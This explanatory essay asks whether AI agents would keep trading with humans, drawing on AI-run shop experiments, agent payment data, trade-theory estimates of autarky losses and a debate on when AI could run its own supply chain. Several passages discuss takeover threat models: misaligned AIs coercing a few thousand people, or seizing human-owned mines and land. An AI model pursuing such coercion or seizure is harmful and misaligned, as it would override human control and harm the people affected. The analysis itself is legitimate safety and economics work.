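In the first phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, Claudius lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second phase, it had newer models, a customer database, better web search and a rule requiring it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. People still stocked the machines, approved purchases and helped the agents when they ran into trouble. Claudius and Cash were about to agree on a fixed price for a large January delivery of onions when a colleague told them that a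 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

The two agents could message each other at any hour for almost nothing, but they sometimes spent the whole night messaging about "eternal transcendence". Cheap communication lowers the cost of doing business only if the agents use it for that purpose.

Luna's gift shop, Andon Market, is a harder test. Five months after it opened in April 2026, a little over $60,000 of its $100,000 budget was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what the AI alone had cost to run. That is about $4,000 a month in sales, less than the $7,500 rent reported in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

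Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a reporter who had to order a soda by telephone from Luna, the AI running the store, while a human clerk stood at the counter. Luna mistook the brand, Olipop, for "lollipop" and replied that the shop didn't sell any. This is the O-ring problem with the roles reversed, since the AI was the weak step in a sale that two people could have finished in seconds.

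Luna was also slow to deal with staff problems. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy. It recommended firing the employee only after Andon Labs prompted it to look for the policy, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out.

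Another agent, Mona, had similar trouble running a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in roughly the first month the café had sales of $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup. Mona arranged electricity, permits and wholesaler accounts, but then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs thought Mona had forgotten earlier orders once they dropped out of its limited working memory.

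These shops are weak evidence about whether AIs would come to prefer trading with each other, because their makers designed them to sell to people. Their AI-to-AI dealings are mostly inside the firm, where, according to Fortune, a lead agent hands purchasing, customer messages and logistics to agents below it. The shops get their goods from human businesses, and one employee said many of Luna's come from Amazon.

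### Agents that bargain with each other

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used AI agents as both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, 69 employees each spent less than ten minutes telling an AI what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents got $100 each and traded for a week on the company's chat system, and no human approved any of the deals. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Afterwards the employees met and swapped the goods.

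Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market alongside the real one. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is a lot when the median price was $12. People did not notice the difference, rating the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

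The experiment showed that AI agents can find partners, haggle and close deals in ordinary language without supervision. It had no comparison market in which people did their own bargaining, so we can't tell whether the agents did this more cheaply. Enforcement was also unusually easy, because everyone worked for the same company and handed over the goods in person. With less than ten minutes of instructions, the agents sometimes lacked information about what their owners needed, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

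In nearly every deal, one person's item went to another person. In one exception, an employee had told the agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Even then, a person had approved the purchase and provided the money.

The hidden losses may matter more for people's place in such markets than the number of deals does. If people can't tell that a slightly weaker AI is costing them money, they probably won't notice when they themselves bargain badly against a much stronger one. They could keep trading with AIs while getting less and less out of it.

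### What AI agents buy

The clearest evidence that AI agents can trade with little friction comes from payments. In 1997 the designers of the web's main protocol reserved error code 402 for pages that require payment, but for decades hardly anyone used it because no payment system could handle the small sums involved. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase built a payment system called x402 around the code. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) explains that when an agent asks for data, the seller's server returns the code with a price and a payment address. The agent's software sends the money in a stablecoin, a digital token worth a dollar, and receives the data. Nobody opens an account or approves the purchase. The fees on a three-cent card payment can exceed three cents, while an x402 payment costs less than a cent to settle.

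Use has grown quickly. wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* cites Chainalysis figures showing that agents had made only about 1,500 payments by mid-2025 and have since made more than 138 million on Base, a network linked to Coinbase. In late 2025 the median wallet made its first x402 payment 73 days after it was first funded. By the third quarter of 2026 the gap was 18 minutes, so people now seem to be setting up wallets specifically for agents.

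The sums are tiny. About 87% of the payments on Base were for ten cents or less, and FintecDaily puts the total across all networks at just over $50 million. Estimates of recent volume differ widely. iProUP reports $24 million for 30 days in July 2026, but its article *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins*, which draws on Token Terminal data, gives about $368,000 for the busiest week of the year. Both can be right only if they count different things. Even at the higher rate, a year of payments would total less than $300 million, or about three dollars in every million of a $100 trillion world economy.

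These payments fit the prediction that friction would matter first for small digital purchases. But most of them are hardly trade between AIs. The largest category is payment for the use of AI models, at perhaps two cents for an answer or eight cents for a piece of code. Data and search come next. The companies that sell the most model use, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have human shareholders and staff.

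Deals in which one agent hires another are rarer. *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a running count by the data service ASPERN, puts the total ever settled between agents at about $1.0 million. 446 addresses make 87% of all the agent payments it tracks, and about half of the 39,843 addresses that have ever paid did so only once. ASPERN can match only 584 of the 39,843 to a named agent, so some of the rest may belong to ordinary scripts or people testing the system.

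Even where payments are cheap, an agent's reliability is still hard to judge. Ten addresses wrote 38% of the agent ratings that ASPERN has read, and most rated agents have a rating from only one source. When the service tried to contact 2,040 computers that were supposed to host agents, 270 answered. An agent looking for a reliable supplier would often do better with a well-known human company, whose reputation and legal address make it easier to hold to a promise. For now, this gives AIs a reason to keep buying from people.

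Developers generally give agents their budgets, so most of this spending presumably starts with a human's money and request. Payment records can't confirm this, because an agent that buys search results for a student's essay leaves the same record as one that buys them to make money for itself. If agents began to earn most of their money from other agents, the daily count of payments might not change.

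## How much an AI sector would lose by cutting itself off

AI systems that could manage without people might still trade with them because they gained from it. How long they kept trading would depend partly on how much they gained. Economists have methods for measuring what a country loses when it stops trading, and for a large economy the loss is often only a few per cent of income. They developed these methods for countries and did not apply them to AI, so treating the AI sector as a country is an extrapolation. It still gives a rough idea of how large the loss would be and how it would change as the sector grew.

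### Trading with someone who is worse at everything

Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or do 50 repairs in an hour, while a human can make one chip or do two repairs. The AI is better at both, so it might seem to have no reason to hire the human. But each repair takes time in which the AI could have made two chips, while it costs the human only half a chip. At a price of one chip per repair, both gain:

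- The human spends an hour on two repairs and receives two chips, instead of making one.
- The AI pays two chips and saves the time it needs to make four.

Any price between half a chip and two chips would leave both better off. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Ossa and Redding (2026) explain in *The Economics of Tariffs* that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is less efficient at producing everything, as long as their relative costs differ.

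The principle is little help in estimating how large the gains are. The AI gains two chips for each hour of human work, which is 2% of what it can make in an hour. If it became ten times faster at both jobs, it would still gain two chips, but that would be only 0.2% of its hourly output. If it improved at repairs alone, until it could do 200 an hour, it would give up half a chip for each repair, as the human does, and neither side would gain from trading.

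### Horses, land and sunlight

Gains from trade don't guarantee anyone a living. Suppose anyone can run another copy of the AI for $5 an hour. Competition would then push the price of a chip down to 5 cents and the price of a repair to 10 cents. A human who does two repairs an hour earns 20 cents, which buys four chips. That is four times as many as the human could have made alone, but 20 cents an hour isn't enough to live on.

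Yudkowsky made this point with horses. The usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that all workers go on existing whatever they earn, but a horse's work may be worth less than its hay, and people sent horses to glue factories after cars arrived.

In an essay about sunlight, Yudkowsky disputed the argument that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagined AIs that surround the Sun with solar collectors to capture all its energy. Earth receives about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for it would mean giving up that fraction of the energy. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77. The AIs could easily spare the sunlight and still not leave it for Earth, just as Arnault could easily spare $77 and still not give it to you.

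You also couldn't get the $77 by selling him an Oreo, even if he would enjoy it that much, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. People who wanted to trade for their sunlight would have the same problem. The AIs would gain only if people could use the light to make something the AIs valued more than what the AIs could make with it, and Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if people could. He added that Europeans who reached the Americas did not always find the inhabitants' labour more profitable than their land.

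The best reply from trade theory relies on the fact that people, unlike horses, can own property. Ossa and Redding point out that a country that opens to trade can still consume what it produced before, so if it chooses something else, it must be at least as well off. Similarly, if people kept their land and energy, they could go on growing food and making things for one another, however cheap AI labour became.

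Owners might do much better than that. If a field yields $1,000 of crops a year and an AI firm could earn $5,000 by covering it with solar panels, the farmer who owns it could rent it out for $4,000 and buy food. A tenant farmer would lose the field to the AI firm. Ossa and Redding stress that trade creates winners and losers within a country, and that the winners could compensate the losers but typically don't. So the reply applies better to humanity as a whole than to people who own nothing.

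Another reply is that computing power may stay scarce. An AI that is short of chips or electricity does best to use them for what it values most and pay people to do the rest, even if it could do the rest better. In the example with copies, the human's wage depends on what a copy costs to run. If a copy costs $5 an hour, the human earns 20 cents, but if it costs $5,000 an hour, the human earns $200. This is a good reason to expect some well-paid human work while demand for computing exceeds supply, but a weaker reason to expect that work to last, because high prices encourage people and AIs to build more computers.

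Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize with Erdil and Besiroglu, objected that Yudkowsky had shown only that comparative advantage does not guarantee people a high price. People may still have things worth selling, and taking land by force has its own costs. Yudkowsky said he was disputing only the idea that the size of the solar system makes uncaring AIs safe. He seems right about that, since an owner with plenty may still want more. But his argument gives people who own land and energy reason to worry only if taking these things would cost the AIs less than renting them.

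### A formula for the loss

Comparative advantage shows that trade can benefit both sides, but we need a different tool to estimate by how much. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in several standard models of trade, the share of its real income that a country would lose by moving to autarky is

loss = 1 − λ^(1/θ).

Here λ is the share of its spending that goes on its own output, and θ is the trade elasticity, which measures how sharply buyers turn away from imports when the cost of trading rises. If θ is 5, a 1% rise in that cost cuts imports by about 5% relative to purchases at home.

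The formula works because buyers' response to prices shows how much they need imports. If a small price rise makes them switch to local goods, those goods must be nearly as good, and losing the imports altogether would do little harm. Imports that people keep buying at almost any price must be hard to replace. For the United States in 2000, λ was 0.93, and with θ between 5 and 10, Arkolakis and colleagues put the loss from autarky at only 0.7–1.4% of income.

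These are the losses for other values of λ:

| Share of spending on own output (λ) | Loss if θ = 5 | Loss if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.2% | 1% |

If we treat the AI sector as a country, it would lose less by ending trade with people as it came to supply more of its own needs. A sector that bought half of what it used from people would lose about an eighth of its income, while one that bought a hundredth would lose almost none.

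The two sides could lose very different shares of their income. Suppose the AI sector is 50 times the size of the human economy and spends 1% of its income on human goods, while people spend half of theirs on what AIs make, so that trade is balanced. With θ at 5, a complete break would cost the AI sector 0.2% of its income and people 13% of theirs. But 0.2% of the AI sector's income equals about a tenth of everything humans produce. If the AIs cared about that income, they might pay people quite well to keep trading, even though they could easily do without the trade.

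The formula also assumes balanced trade, which an AI sector with human shareholders would not have. It would send people goods as dividends and get nothing in return at the time. Cutting itself off would therefore leave the sector with more to reinvest, at its owners' expense. AIs that made the decision for themselves might see that as an advantage.

### When countries stopped trading, or started

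Governments have very rarely cut off nearly all of their own country's trade, but the United States did in December 1807. Britain and France were at war and had been seizing American ships, so President Thomas Jefferson asked Congress to ban ships from leaving for foreign ports. The embargo lasted until March 1809.

Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, used monthly prices to estimate the cost of the US trade embargo of 1807–09. Cotton, flour, tobacco and rice lost their foreign buyers and fell in price by about 27%, while imported goods rose by about a third. At these new prices, the country's pre-embargo trade was worth $47 million to it. Irwin subtracted the tariffs the government still collected, a small inflow of money from abroad, and rough allowances for people switching to other products. That left a loss of $33 million, or about 5% of national income, when exports and shipping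 earned about 13% of national income. Irwin's 2001 working paper had put the loss at 8%, so the figure is far from exact.

The loss was smaller than the share of trade partly because some goods still got through and Americans made substitutes for others. Workshops around Philadelphia produced more carpets, glass, soap and chemicals, but they could not replace coffee, tea and sugar.

We can also use the embargo to test the formula. Esposito (2020), in *Estimating the welfare costs of autarky*, calculated that the share of spending on American goods rose from 0.83 to 0.91, and estimated from earlier years that θ was about 2.6. With these values, the formula gives a loss of 3.6%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 8%. This is close to Irwin's result, which is encouraging because the two methods differ, though both rely on patchy data from the same period.

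Japan moved in the opposite direction when it opened its ports in the late 1850s, under pressure from Western powers, after more than 200 years of isolation. Within seven years it had almost free trade. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) asked how much richer Japan would have had to be in 1851–1853 to afford what trade could have brought it. They valued Japan's later imports and exports at the prices from before it opened. Japan imported goods that had been expensive at home and exported goods that had been cheap, so at the old prices the imports were worth more than the exports.

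The difference came to at most 8–9% of GDP. This is an upper limit because it leaves out the rising cost of producing more for export. An earlier estimate by J. Richard Huber was as high as 65%, but it relied mainly on price changes for some key goods and didn't properly account for how much of them Japan traded. Bernhofen and Brown (2017) later put the gains at about 7% of GDP in *Gains from trade*, and noted that this is more than newer trade models predict.

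A modern economy that makes most of what it uses would lose a similar share if it stopped trading. Americans spend about 8 cents of every dollar on imports, and Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare's *The US Gains from Trade* reviews estimates that put the country's gains from trade at 2–8% of GDP. With λ at 0.92 and θ at 5, the simple formula gives less than 2%, slightly below that range.

None of these countries depended on foreigners to survive. Americans in 1808 had farms, firewood and workshops, and Japan had supported itself for two centuries. AI today could not keep running without people, so an AI sector that cut itself off now would lose nearly everything. The estimates of 5% or 8% become relevant only once an AI sector can survive alone.

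They also leave out much of what trade does over time. To isolate the gains from specialisation, Bernhofen and Brown chose a period before Japan adopted foreign production methods on a large scale. Those methods later did much to transform the country. Ossa and Redding also note that models of this kind can't account for long periods of growth led by trade, such as those in South Korea, Taiwan and China.

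### Inputs with no substitute

Using a single value of θ assumes that all imports are about equally easy to replace. Ossa (2012), in *Why Trade Matters After All*, argued that this leaves out most of the gains from trade. Imports in the average industry matter little, but an economy may hardly function without a few critical imports. Ossa and Redding give the example of an industrial country with no oil of its own.

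Suppose an economy has two industries of equal size and buys 10% of each product from abroad. In one industry the imports are easy to replace and θ is 9.5. In the other they are hard to replace and θ is 0.5. The average is 5, and using that average in the formula gives a loss of 2%. But we should average the exponents, which are 1/θ:

(1/9.5 + 1/0.5) / 2 ≈ 1.05.

The loss is then 1 − 0.9^1.05, or about 10%, five times as much. Nearly all of the loss comes from the second industry. If θ in that industry fell towards zero, the loss would approach 100%, however little the economy spent on the imports.

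Ossa estimated separate elasticities for 251 industries and applied them to the world's largest economies in 2007. The median gain from trade was 55.9% of autarky income, compared with 16.9% when all industries shared a single elasticity. Measured against income with trade, as in the formula above, the median economy would lose about 36% by closing its borders instead of 14%. On average, the most important tenth of industries accounted for roughly 90% of the gains.

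The exact figures depend heavily on how finely Ossa divided the economy. With only 28 traded industries, the median gain fell from 55.9% to 35.2%. The general point depends less on this choice, because any average will hide a few imports that are very hard to replace.

The share of its inputs that an AI sector buys from people could therefore be a poor guide to how much it needs them. Like Yudkowsky's factory that makes 99% of its own parts, it might still be unable to operate without one machine or chemical from a human supplier. The sector would then have a strong reason to keep trading with people, but an equally strong one to find a substitute. The elasticities describe how past buyers responded with the technology they had. Irwin expected that American manufacturers would have replaced far more imports if the embargo had lasted longer, and very capable AIs might find substitutes much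 faster than people did in 1808.

### How long the gains would last

If AIs can learn to make everything they buy from people, differences in growth alone could gradually eliminate the AI sector's gains from trading with them. In the earlier example of AI trade drifting away from humans, people's share fell from half to about 0.25% in ten years. With θ at 5, the AI sector's loss from cutting itself off would fall from 13% of its income to 0.05% over those ten years.

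That result changes if people own or make something that has no good substitute. Suppose every robot needs a gram of a metal that only human-owned mines produce. If AIs make everything else in the robot ten times cheaper and build far more robots, the mines can't meet the demand and the price of the metal rises, perhaps until it makes up most of a robot's cost. The share that AIs spend on human goods would then grow as they became more productive, and the owners of the mines could become very rich. The AIs would keep trading with people until they found another metal or took over the mines.

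The losses in the table are also one-off drops in income, which matter less to a sector that is growing fast. A sector that doubled every year would make up a 2% loss in 11 days and a 13% loss in about ten weeks. A small fall in the growth rate would do far more damage. If leaving meant doubling every 13 months instead of every 12, the sector would be about 41% smaller after ten years than if it had stayed. AIs that wanted to grow would therefore have a lasting reason to stay if people were still contributing ideas, data or discoveries that helped AIs improve. If AIs already did all the research better themselves, the one-off loss would be most of what they gave up.

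The size of the gains also limits what people could charge for access to their economy. Suppose that taxes and regulations cost the AI sector 2% of its income, and that it could escape them by leaving. With θ at 5, it would be better off leaving once it made more than about 90% of what it used. In the example with two industries, leaving at that point would still lose it about 10%, so it would accept the 2% and stay. People could therefore charge much more while they supplied something that AIs couldn't replace. Once they no longer did, AIs would willingly pay only a very low tax, and anything higher would depend on people's ability to enforce it.

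## Whether AI could run its own supply chain

An AI sector would lose little by ending trade with people only if it could survive on its own. In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, which together could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

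Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten. She studies whether AI could take over the world, and she chose this milestone partly because AIs that wiped out humanity before reaching it would also destroy themselves. But she thinks AIs could take over without reaching it, and hold lasting control while people still did important physical work for them.

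Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects a much longer wait. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he put the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10% and the chance that it never happens at 10–20%. His median was 50 years. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, but he doubts that it would have enough capable bodies to use that intelligence.

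### From quartz to data centres

A self-sufficient AI population would first have to keep its power on. Transformers fail, roofs leak and cooling pumps wear out, so the AIs would need robots to repair and eventually replace nearly everything around them. To multiply, they could begin by making their software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations to run the chips. Over longer periods, Cotra expects they would also have to replace raw materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

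At present people do this work, in a supply chain that spans several continents. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, in factories known as fabs. Cotra says demand from AI companies is already straining TSMC. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* puts the price of a server with eight current AI chips at about $275,000, or about $425,000 with the building, power supply, cooling and networking. Each server draws about 12 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten average American homes.

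Nobody seems to have counted the people in the AI supply chain. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of them, and she would like someone to map the whole chain and track how the number changes. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that it is hard to say where the chain ends. Chips depend on mining and shipping, which depend on thousands of other products.

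### The last few per cent

In the summer of 1980, engineers in a NASA study designed a factory for the Moon that would dig up lunar soil and use it to build more of itself, starting from a 100-ton "seed" of robots, chemical processing equipment and machine tools. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated that if the seed could make 100 tons of its own components a year, and every new machine helped build more, output could pass four billion tons a year after 18 years, roughly the output of all human industry at the time. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), NASA's incoming leadership chose not to fund the plan.

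The study's most useful idea for AI is closure, the extent to which a system can supply everything it needs to build and run itself. A factory with complete closure makes all its own parts from its own materials, using its own energy and instructions.

Closure is difficult because a machine that makes a part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and each kind requires on average half a new kind to make it. The designers must add 500 kinds, then 250 for those, and so on, for a total of 2,000. If each kind requires m new ones, the total is

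1,000 / (1 − m).

The factory needs 10,000 kinds of part if m is 0.9, and 100,000 if m is 0.99. As m approaches 1, the number grows without limit. The world economy clearly passes this test, since its people and machines make all its machines. Freitas and Zachary noted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

Raw materials cause a similar problem, which the NASA team measured. For each chemical element, the soil that a factory must process to build a kilogram of new factory is

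soil needed = share of the element in the factory / (share in the soil × share recovered).

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports that soil in the Moon's dark plains averages 13.2% iron but only 14.4 parts per million of copper. If a machine were half iron and 1% copper, and the factory recovered every atom of both metals, each kilogram of machine would require 3.8 kilograms of soil for its iron and almost 700 kilograms for its copper.

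The team's own designs followed the same pattern. They reached 90% closure after processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a design with 18 elements and nearly 3,000 for one with 84. The report suggested it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and ship the rest from Earth as "vitamins".

Earth has far richer ores than the Moon, so these ratios don't carry over to an AI sector here, but the list of vitamins partly does. Freitas and Zachary thought it might include ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics, which are light but very hard to make. Importing chips would have been a small inconvenience for the lunar factory. An AI population can't run without them, so it would be like Yudkowsky's factory that has to buy one expensive chip.

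### Hands and elbows

Lee doubts that current humanoid robots have good enough hands. Human hands are full of touch sensors that let people pick up fragile things without crushing them, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Collier mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers have no sensors that could record what human fingers feel, so AI has no such data to learn from. She added that engineers might work around this, as they did with self-driving cars, whose lidar and radar make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

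Cotra thinks robots' control software holds them back more than their bodies do. Some of the best evidence for this comes from remotely operated machines. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also used remote-controlled machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If people can do this much with such crude hands, good enough AI should get much more out of existing robots.

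Lee partly accepted this. He said that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, even if somebody had to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Lee was more worried about durability. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's robots, which were boxes on wheels, delivered lunch, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profit margins held them back. A humanoid robot has many more moving parts, and using one would make little economic sense if a motor in its elbow wore out every week and the robot had to go back to the factory.

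Binder's figures show how much a robot's value depends on the cost of such repairs. He imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. It pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The robot does $5,040 worth of work a week, so a $500 weekly repair would hardly matter, but a $10,000 one would cost more than the work is worth.

In a self-sufficient population, robots would also have to do the repairs. Suppose that building one robot takes 1,000 hours of robot labour, counting all the work from mining onwards. Robots that wore out after 900 hours of work would die out even if they did nothing but build robots, like the mining robots in Alexander's loop when they produce too little steel. Robots that lasted 2,000 hours could each build two successors, but only if none had to spend time on power stations, fabs or data centres. A robot might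 therefore be profitable in a human-run factory but wear out too soon to support an AI population without human help.

### What humanoid robots do now

If robots with human-like abilities were already in production, Lee would expect their numbers and costs to follow a fairly predictable curve. Shipments of today's less capable humanoids are rising fast. Estimates for 2025 range from about 13,000 (TechNode, *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says*, 2026) to around 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). CGTN also puts revenue at $440 million, or about $24,000 per robot. In the first nine months of 2026, manufacturers shipped more than 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

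Lee spoke of needing 100 million to a billion robots to replace human workers. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports a forecast of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which means growth of about 70% a year. At that rate, the total ever built would pass 100 million in 2039. If shipments instead doubled every year from 2026, the total would pass 100 million in 2036, the year Cotra's ten-year forecast ends.

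Most of these robots don't do the work that would keep an AI population running. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Manufacturing accounted for 13%, or roughly 2,900 robots, and warehouses and logistics for 5%. But TechNode's figures for the same period put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. The two counts probably use different categories. For example, a robot that greets visitors at a theme park could be counted under either entertainment or commercial use.

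The business of supplying humanoid robots to greet visitors is growing. Vedomosti reports that the largest maker, AgiBot, expects to have about 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, while factories and warehouses are mostly still running trials. Exceptions include a project by the robot maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan, whose pharmacy robots have moved from a trial to everyday use. Industry insiders quoted in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* cautioned that large-scale production was not enough, and that robots would also have to work for long periods in real factories and shops.

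So the shipments support Cotra's view of how fast production can grow, but provide little evidence about durability. Binder writes that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which takes far less skill than repairing a lithography machine.

### What the textbooks leave out

Even a robot with perfect dexterity would need to know how to do the work. Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and find hard to write down.

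Cotra answered that companies would train AI on this knowledge because automating valuable work is profitable, and that AIs might also learn well enough to work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. They could do a new task badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure that automating fab jobs would be so profitable. He assumed that fabs had already automated most routine tasks and needed people mainly to fix machines, so replacing them would save on salaries but might not speed up production. Cotra replied that the larger gain would come from building more fabs. Collier added that companies repeatedly run into a shortage of trained staff when they try to move chip production to the United States.

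Cotra seems right that there is money in it, and AIs could learn from the experts while those experts were still at work, which is much easier than starting after they had vanished. But trial and error in a fab is slow however fast the AI thinks. A wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced fab, so fixing a fault that shows up only in finished chips could take two and a half years if it needed ten attempts. Running many attempts at once would help if there were enough working fabs.

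### Thousands of people or tens of millions

An AI population could also depend on only a small share of humanity. Cotra asked Lee about one that needed only a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces so that AIs could tell them what to do. Lee thought it would take far more people, probably tens of millions. He thought a society run this way would be possible in theory at least a decade before full self-sufficiency, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

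Cotra then explained that she was imagining millions of robots, with thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee still disagreed, because the gaps are spread all over the world. People climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile that supplies an essential material, somebody still has to be in Chile to do the other 1%.

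If keeping today's AI running takes 30 million people, these are the numbers it would still need as machines took over more of the work:

| Share of the work that machines do | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1,500,000 |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

Lee expects robots to take over 95–99% of a typical job, which would still leave work for hundreds of thousands of people or more. If the AI sector grew tenfold in the meantime, it would need ten times as many. Having to staff many separate sites could raise the number again. For example, 10,000 mines, ports and power plants that each needed one person on site at all hours would employ about 50,000 people, because covering every shift of the week takes roughly five workers.

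However, the person doing the last 1% of the work in Chile may not have to be there. If the robots had adequate bodies and lacked only judgement, someone in an office thousands of miles away could steer them when they got stuck. Lee's argument from geography is therefore strongest if the robots' bodies are the main limit, and he and Cotra disagree about whether they are.

The number of people AIs would need matters because a few thousand people are much easier to recruit or threaten than tens of millions. Cotra worries that once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, misaligned AIs could manage with people they had coerced or volunteers who had taken their side.

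### Car factories and coached workers

Some forecasters expect AI to build its industrial base much faster than robot makers are expanding today. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said a company with superintelligent AI might buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots, since cars and robots use similar parts and materials. Most of the robots wouldn't be humanoid. The company would want mining robots, construction robots, self-driving vehicles and machine tools to build more factories.

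Millions of people would do much of the work at first. An AI could watch an unskilled worker through a phone and explain where each part goes, so the company could build factories before it had many robots. Tacit knowledge would be less of a problem, because a single AI that had learned a skill could coach everyone who needed it. On this route to self-sufficiency, the company would at first depend unusually heavily on human workers.

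*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans production and governments waive most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come to work there for very high pay. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. A fully autonomous robot economy would double in size in about a year, but the zones grow faster at first because they can buy from the human economy and take over its old equipment. That advantage fades as the zones become too large for the human economy to supply.

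A million robots a month is almost 190 times the rate at which manufacturers shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. It is less extreme compared with the output of the car industry, which makes about 90 million vehicles a year, most of them far heavier than a robot. Finding enough metal and motors would probably be easier than making robots that could do the work.

Binder reached a similar doubling time from government statistics. His method uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs certain amounts of ore and electricity, and a power station needs certain amounts of steel and machinery. Binder added the cost of robots and computing to replace all human labour, then calculated how fast the economy could grow if it used everything it produced to build more capacity. With factories running at the high rates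 expected in an emergency, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* puts the growth rate at 0.788 a year, so the doubling time is

ln 2 / 0.788 ≈ 0.88 years,

or about ten and a half months. Allowing for construction delays lengthens this, though to well under two years. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, who also assumed full automation, reached a broadly similar result in 2025.

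Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without extra workers, so most output goes to consumption. Even with AI that could do all human work, Binder thinks the changeover would take several years. Electricity output would take about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions.

In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, one reader argued that advanced chips could hold back the growth of an automated economy because fabs are extremely complex and take a long time to build. The reply was that chips make up only a small share of the machinery such an economy needs, so companies could spend much more on them without slowing overall growth. That may be true, but more spending doesn't always get fabs built faster. The reply also conceded that the analysis might have missed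 a chip bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry, which would be the same problem as NASA's "vitamins", the parts a self-replicating factory can't make for itself.

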